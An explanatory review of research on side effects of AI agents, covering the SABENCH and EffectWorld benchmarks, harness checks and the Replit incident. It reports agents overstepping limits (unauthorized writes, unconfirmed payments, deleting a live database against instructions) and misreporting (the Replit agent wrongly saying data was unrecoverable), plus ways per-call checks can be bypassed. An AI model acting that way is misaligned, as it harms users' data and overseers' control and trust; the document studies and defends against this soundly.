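In this study, a pitfall is a way for the task to fail. The further training rewards the warning model when the agent completes its task, so a warning about losing a colleague's files would earn no reward unless the loss also stopped the task. The same design could in principle warn of side effects, but someone would have to label examples of harm that didn't prevent the agent from completing its task.

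*Outcome-Aware Agents* describes a planner that does test for harm. It simulates each candidate action, discards those whose predicted results violate a safety condition, and defers the decision if none remain. The researchers tested it on artificial systems whose cause-and-effect relationships they knew completely, so they could check every prediction. Someone must first choose the safety condition, as with an avoid condition.

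### Unauthorized changes in office tasks

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects in ordinary office work. Its benchmark, SABENCH, contains 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers ran 11 models once on each task, for a total of 2,211 runs.

For each task, they listed the writes, or changes to stored data, that the user's request authorizes. A program then replays the agent's tool calls and computes

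unauthorized writes = successful writes ∖ authorized writes

after allowing for a few bookkeeping changes. Unlike Klassen and colleagues' definition of a side effect, this covers changes that the agent later reverses. It also classifies a change by whether the user permitted it, not by whether the goal mentions it.

Agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized write in 15.2%. For each of the four kinds of trap in the tasks, the table gives an example and the number of runs with an unauthorized write, calculated from the reported rates.

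| Trap | Request | Unauthorized write | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Forwarding one of two emails with that subject without asking which | 192 of 495 (38.8%) |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest packet request | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 44 of 561 (7.8%) |
| Cascade | Move a review meeting | Sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 38 of 583 (6.5%) |
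| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 63 of 572 (11.0%) |

The researchers report that 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorized write. They count every run on an ambiguous task as successful, because such a task has no goal condition and the agent should ask a question before changing anything. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized write.

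Models with similar task completion rates differed greatly in side effects, so completion rate is a poor guide to how often an agent changes things it shouldn't. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorized writes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 met it in 87.6% and made unauthorized writes in 23.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorized writes, at 5.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 was in the middle at 13.4%.

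Agents made unauthorized writes in 22.1% of runs when the target belonged to a recurring series, an email thread or a group of linked tickets, compared with 9.4% when it stood alone. This is an association and may not be causal, because the two groups of tasks may differ in other ways.

Some of the judgements about permission are debatable. Three people outside the research team reviewed a sample of writes. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those. Counting only changes visible outside the organization lowers the rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. The tasks also contain deliberate traps, so none of these rates is an estimate for everyday use.

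### Unforeseen or disregarded?

SABENCH does not record what the agents expected to happen. However, each model had the complete starting state in its input, including the second email from Alice and the outside partners on the meeting, though it may not have used these facts.

The type of trap gives some further evidence of whether an agent foresaw the effect. An agent that comments on an internal ticket must expect the comment to appear there, so its mistake is about what the user permitted. An agent that replies to the wrong email probably meant to reply to the right one, so it did not foresee the effect. Ambiguous requests could involve either failure, because the agent may have guessed despite the instruction to every model to ask, or it may not have noticed that there were two candidates.

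A small follow-up study compared two remedies on 115 tasks with three models. A prompt requiring confirmation before changes reduced unauthorized writes by 52–71%, but it also lowered the share of completed tasks by 13–17 percentage points. A structured preview of each write lowered completion less, but it reduced unauthorized writes significantly only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Previews might have helped more if the agents' main difficulty were failing to see what a call would change. This is weak evidence that the main difficulty lies elsewhere, since a preview can repeat the mistake that led to the call.

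Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, studied the same question with much smaller models. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office in which every tool declares its type of effect and its footprint:

| Type | What the tool does | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes an answer without using stored data | Do not call it for a value already known |
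| Read | Reads stored data | Do not repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that the agent can correct later | Read the data before changing it |
| Destructive | Deletes data, contacts people or moves money | Wait for the user's confirmation |

The model's input normally includes the tool's name and description but not these declarations. Its instructions include the rule to confirm before any irreversible action. Even so, Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks. It asked for confirmation before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending email. The model almost certainly predicted that a tool for sending email would send it, but it may have disregarded the rule or failed to recognize that sending is irreversible.

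Training on examples of careful behaviour removed these violations and raised the share of completed tasks from 53% to 99%. But the caution did not transfer well to an online shop with tools that had not appeared in the training. In 547 tasks there, the model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls before the training and 24 after it. In some of those 24 cases, the agent paid for an item without asking, then paid again when the user objected to the wording of its answer. The model seems to have learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before irreversible actions in general.

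Kovalenko and Redchych then added the declared effects to the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names during training. Unconfirmed calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19. The new descriptions supplied the missing information about effects, so the remaining violations suggest that these models did not give it enough weight. The result may not hold for large models, which follow instructions better.

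The pitfall study gives similar evidence for a larger model, although it covers only failures of the model's own task. When a pilot version passed on only forecasts of a pitfall, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its action after 37% of the warnings in ScienceWorld and 46% on websites. It may sometimes have been right to keep its original plan, since a forecast can be wrong.

Tests that ask agents to do something plainly harmful do not show whether agents foresee side effects, because the harm is what the user asked for. One such test is AgentHarm, which Kovalenko and Redchych mention and which measures how readily agents complete these requests. A more direct experiment would have an agent list everything it expects a tool call to change before making the call. An agent that lists a harmful change and proceeds anyway has disregarded it. If the change is missing from the list, the agent probably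 did not foresee it, though it may have expected the change and left it out.

### A deleted production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He reported in public posts that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data, but he later found that he could.

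Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development work and called this unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

A plan for building an app might include the step "update the database". This step has a harmless refinement that changes a test copy and a harmful one that changes the live data. A description shows the difference only if it includes both the command and the database it will run on. Replit's remedy removes the harmful refinement, so the agent no longer has to recognize it.

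It is less clear whether the agent foresaw the loss. It later wrote that it had panicked, but a language model can produce such an explanation without a reliable record of what led to the action. The instruction to change nothing applied whether or not the agent predicted the deletion, but failed to prevent it because the instruction was only text in the model's input.

### Which checks can stop an agent

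*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates three decisions about an action. The model proposes it, the harness (the program that runs the model and its tools) applies a policy to it, and the service that holds the data finally authorizes it. A check that only adds text to the model's input can influence the proposal but cannot block the action.

Tool annotations are advisory. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider mark it as read-only, destructive or idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect). According to Kovalenko and Redchych, the specification describes these labels as hints. They also cite a census of 98,291 tools, which found that the labels were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does. A harness can enforce a rule based on the labels, such as blocking every call to a tool labelled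 destructive until the user confirms it, but this rule would miss a destructive tool labelled read-only.

EffectWorld also checks the agent's behaviour. A program replays the agent's calls from the starting state and detects unconfirmed deletions, repeated writes and changes to unrelated objects, without relying on the agent's account. This is possible because the researchers wrote the whole simulated world. Nobody can replay a real company's email and customers this way. Unlike a footprint that a verifier has proved from code, the replay also covers only the calls the agent made.

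Simulated tools let people observe a dangerous action without its real consequences. In ToolEmu, a language model generates the tools' responses. This is quick to set up, but the responses are only predictions. If the model simulating the server overlooks the link in the cache, the test will wrongly show the project folder intact. A simulator with real code and data is more reliable for the parts it includes.

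In a dry run, the tool itself lists the changes it would make, without making them. The list comes from the tool's code and current data, so it can include a file the agent did not know about. But the list is only as accurate as the code that produces it, and the data may change before the real run. It also normally covers only the tool's own changes, not those made by a colleague's script that reacts to them.

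*CASEL* (2026) proposes a layer between the agent and its tools that determines how closely to examine each action. Suppose a search and a bank transfer each have a 20% chance of being wrong. A check based only on uncertainty would treat them alike, even though the agent can easily repeat the search but may never recover the money. *CASEL* therefore also considers consequences and reversibility. This makes good use of limited capacity for checking, but an action that wrongly appears reversible will still get too little scrutiny.

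Least-privilege policies give the agent only the permissions it needs for its task. A program outside the model enforces them, and they do not depend on such predictions. Kovalenko and Redchych cite Progent, which provides a language for writing these policies for individual tool calls. To protect the project folder, however, the enforcement has to apply to the files themselves, because a policy that permits the clear-cache tool by name will not stop that tool from using its own, wider permissions to follow a link.

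Services can also prevent some side effects without the agent foreseeing them. Kovalenko and Redchych cite tests by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where the result of their first attempt was still uncertain or the same request arrived twice. The rate of repeated writes fell from 28% to 4% with an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the service recognize and ignore duplicate requests.

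*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that policies examining one call at a time can allow a series of calls whose combined outcome nobody would permit, as when an agent deletes a server's backups one by one. To prevent this, the harness or the service has to keep a running total across calls.
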